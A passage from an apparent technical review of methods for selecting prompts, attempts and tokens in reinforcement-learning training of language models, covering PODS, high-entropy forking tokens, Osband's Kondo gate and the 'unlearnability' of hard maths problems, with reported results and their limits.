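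Permanently removing solved prompts is also risky, because the model may not keep solving them. In a GRPO run, 19 per cent of the prompts that the model fully solved in the second epoch were no longer fully solved in the third. Still, removal cut the number of attempts per step by 23 per cent and barely changed peak accuracy, which was 46.8 per cent with removal and 46.9 per cent without it.

### Choosing attempts after generation

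Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, leave generation unchanged and shorten the update. A graphics card can generate many attempts at once, and in their test, generation time per token fell by a factor of 21 as the number of attempts per card rose from 8 to 512. The update ran out of memory above 32 attempts per card. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) explains that memory runs out because the backward pass has to store the activations for every long attempt.

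PODS, a method by Xu and colleagues, generates n attempts per prompt and trains on the group of m attempts whose rewards have the largest variance. Xu and colleagues prove that this group can always be formed by taking some attempts from the top of the reward ranking and the rest from the bottom, so the program only has to sort the rewards and try each possible number from the top. When attempts are scored only as right or wrong and there are at least m/2 of each, PODS keeps m/2 right attempts and m/2 wrong ones.

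Suppose 8 of 64 attempts are right and the program keeps 16. It keeps all 8 right attempts and 8 wrong ones, then recalculates the advantages within this subset. The success rate rises from one eighth to one half, which raises S/G from 0.33 to 0.5. This biases the update, because the kept attempts no longer represent what the model usually writes.

Across six combinations of model, task and hardware, PODS reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast in measured time. The models had three to seven billion parameters. In four of the combinations, the GRPO baseline generated only as many attempts as it could train on at once. In the other two, it generated as many as PODS and trained on all of them in several portions.

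Xu and colleagues also included a random control in one setting, primary-school maths problems. Selection by variance performed better throughout training than random selection or keeping only the best attempts, which leaves the model without examples of what to avoid. These comparisons are better evidence for the score than a comparison with GRPO alone would be. Xu and colleagues mention the entropy of attempts as a possible score for future work but did not test it.

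### High-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of entropy. It examines over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. Half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.67. The high-entropy tokens, which the paper calls forking tokens, were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning can take a new direction. Low-entropy tokens mostly completed a word or a formula.

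They then trained three models with DAPO, using gradients from only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives averages over six maths tests.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Tokens per answer, all | Tokens per answer, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

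The gain grew with the size of the model. On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, the 32B model improved from 45.6 to 56.7 per cent. It also did better on programming problems, although it had trained only on maths. Training the 8B model on only the other 80 per cent of tokens, which have low entropy, made it clearly worse than training it on all tokens.

These results support using entropy to identify which tokens matter, but not to save computation, because the program still has to run the backward pass through the whole attempt. The answers also became 24 to 61 per cent longer, which makes generation slower and may account for part of the improvement. The main comparisons don't include training on a random fifth of the tokens, which would show how much of the gain comes from selecting by entropy and how much from using fewer tokens.

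*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why low-entropy tokens contribute so little. Learning whether an attempt was right can change the probabilities for a particular token in it, but the average change, measured as information, cannot exceed the token's entropy. At a token with an entropy of 0.01 nats, the outcome can therefore reveal very little about which choice was better.

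The bound doesn't show that high-entropy tokens matter. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that entropy is often high only because the model could use either of two wordings with the same meaning, such as "company" and "company's". Its method instead replaces a token, has the model finish the answer several times and checks whether the results change. This identifies real forks, where the choice of token affects the result, but requires generating much more text. *CreditFilter* (2026) similarly criticises the 20 per cent rule as a fixed cut-off that doesn't measure whether a token is a fork.

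Emphasizing high-entropy tokens can also make training unstable. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) reports that the token written at a high-entropy position often had a low probability, and that too much emphasis on such tokens can make the gradient very noisy. Some methods therefore favour low-entropy tokens to keep training stable. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) tested selecting tokens by the size of their contribution to the reinforcement-learning loss. Training on high-loss tokens alone improved the model gradually, while training on low-loss tokens alone left it near its starting level.

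### The Kondo gate

Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, proposes a rule that decides which attempts or tokens are worth a backward pass. The name refers to Marie Kondo, who advises people to keep only possessions that "spark joy". The score, which Osband calls delight, is

delight = advantage × surprisal,

where surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its own choice. The program runs the backward pass with probability

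1 / (1 + exp(−(delight − λ) / η)).

λ represents the compute a backward pass takes, and η sets how sharp the cut-off is. When η is close to zero, the program runs the backward pass only if delight exceeds λ. Four cases show how the score behaves when a right answer has an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one has −0.5.

| Probability of the chosen answer | Result | Surprisal | Delight |
|---|---|---|---|
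| 0.1 | right | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | right | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 2.30 | −1.15 |

With the gate's threshold set to 0.2, only the unlikely success in the top row gets a backward pass. The gate skips the confident mistake in the third row, which selection by loss would favour. In reinforcement learning, that mistake rules out only one answer, whereas a success identifies the right one.

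Osband first tested the gate on MNIST as a reinforcement-learning task, in which the network guesses a digit and the only feedback is whether the guess was right. From each batch of 100 images, the program used only the three with the highest delight to compute the gradient. The network learnt faster per forward pass than with standard policy gradient, which uses all 100. It nearly matched a method that weights all the gradient terms by delight, and it reached the same error with about a hundredth of the backward passes.

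The saving in total computation is much smaller, because every image still needs a forward pass. Osband calculates that if a backward pass takes four times as much computation as a forward pass, the gate needs a sixth of the computation of standard policy gradient to reach 5 per cent error. Skipping 97 per cent of the backward passes reduces computation by a factor of about 4.5, and faster learning accounts for the rest. At the usual ratio of two to one, skipping reduces computation by a factor of only 2.8. These are estimates from counts of gradient terms, and Osband did not measure running time.

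Selecting samples by surprisal alone, the part of the score closest to uncertainty, failed on MNIST. Surprisal ranks unlikely failures as high as unlikely successes. Adding surprisal to advantage instead of multiplying them also failed once surprisal had more than about 30% of the weight, because a large surprisal could then outweigh a negative advantage.

In the second task, a small transformer learns to write a sequence of tokens in reverse. The reward is the share of tokens it gets right before its first mistake, and completely correct answers become very rare as sequences get longer. The model learnt to reverse sequences of about 29 tokens when training kept only 3 per cent of the tokens. It reached about 27 when every term was weighted by delight, which took far more backward passes. With a large vocabulary, 3 per cent was too few, and keeping every token with positive delight worked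 more reliably because the number kept can adapt to the task.

The gate has a known failure case, which Osband illustrates with two slot machines. One always pays $1. The other pays $50 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, so it pays only $0.50 on average. A lucky win on the second machine has an advantage of about 49. The win has a delight of about 113 if the model chooses that machine 10 per cent of the time, and about 226 if it has learnt to choose it only 1 per cent of the time. So the better the model becomes at avoiding the worse machine, the higher a lucky win on it scores.

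To test this, Osband added random noise to the reward whenever the network guessed "0". Weighting by delight beat standard policy gradient while the noise was small, but its performance collapsed when the noise's standard deviation reached about 1, whereas standard policy gradient got worse gradually. The test used the version that weights every term, not the gate, but both use the same score.

Both networks were tiny, with about 90,000 parameters for the digits and 100,000 for the reversal task, and the sequences had at most 30 tokens. In a large language model, selecting tokens would save little for the reason given earlier, but selecting whole attempts would avoid this. Osband leaves open whether the gains would hold at that scale.

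### Problems that stay unlearnt

A model can also get lucky by reaching a right answer through bad reasoning. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied maths problems that a model solved less than 10 per cent of the time before training. They call a problem unlearnable if the model got it right at least once during training but still succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they counted only problems that met this definition in three separate runs.

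| Outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| Learnt | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| No right attempt | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems, and the remaining hard problems gave different results in different runs. Of the hard problems that had some correct attempts and gave consistent results across runs, roughly half stayed unlearnt.

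Chen and colleagues tested whether these problems simply had too few right attempts. They adjusted every group to contain one right attempt and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier right attempts where necessary. All the groups then had the same reward variance, 1/8 × 7/8 ≈ 0.11, yet the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. Reward variance therefore shows whether a group can produce a gradient, but not whether it will help the model solve the problem.

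Generating 64 attempts per problem did not close the gap either, nor did fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model. Relaxing two limits on how far an update can change the model made no difference.

The gradients of correct attempts suggest an explanation. On easy problems, these gradients pointed in similar directions, so learning one problem helped with others. On unlearnable problems, the gradients had little in common with each other or with those of any other group. A language model that graded the reasoning also gave lower marks to correct attempts at these problems. In one example, the model being trained described a three-dimensional region as a square, multiplied its area by an eighth and arrived at the correct volume by accident, so reinforcing that attempt teaches it nothing that applies to other problems.

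Selection by difficulty is limited because learnable and unlearnable problems both start with a success rate below 10 per cent, so a pilot stage cannot yet distinguish them. Pilot-Commit would postpone most of both. A rule that favours rare successes, such as the Kondo gate, would tend to select accidental successes along with useful ones. Tracking whether a problem's success rate rises after the model trains on it might separate learnable problems from unlearnable ones, but that takes several epochs.

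More training on related problems helped little. Extra training on a broad mixture of text before reinforcement learning made the gradients of hard problems more similar to those of other problems, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the hard problems then became learnable. All the problems were mathematical, and the models had at most three billion parameters, so larger models may have fewer such failures.

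### Calibration and the diversity of answers

Researchers have measured diversity more often than calibration in this work. Wang and colleagues tracked the average entropy of all tokens during training. It was highest when they trained on the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, lower when they used the top 10, 50 or 100 per cent, and much lower when they used the low-entropy tokens. They interpret high entropy as a sign that the model keeps exploring different lines of reasoning. Some of the entropy could also reflect a wider choice of synonyms, which would not make the reasoning more varied.

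A more practical measure is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, which is higher when the model tries a variety of approaches. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on unlearnable problems and related exercises, this share began to fall on other problems after 20 steps, and the model's single-attempt success rate stopped improving. Training on a narrow set of hard problems can therefore reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

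Neither measure shows whether the model's confidence is reliable. The experiments on Pilot-Commit, PODS and the Kondo gate report accuracy, reward or error, but not ECE. The token-level fine-tuning study doesn't report ECE either, although it uses a reference model to preserve aleatoric uncertainty, which is a specific reason to expect an effect on calibration.
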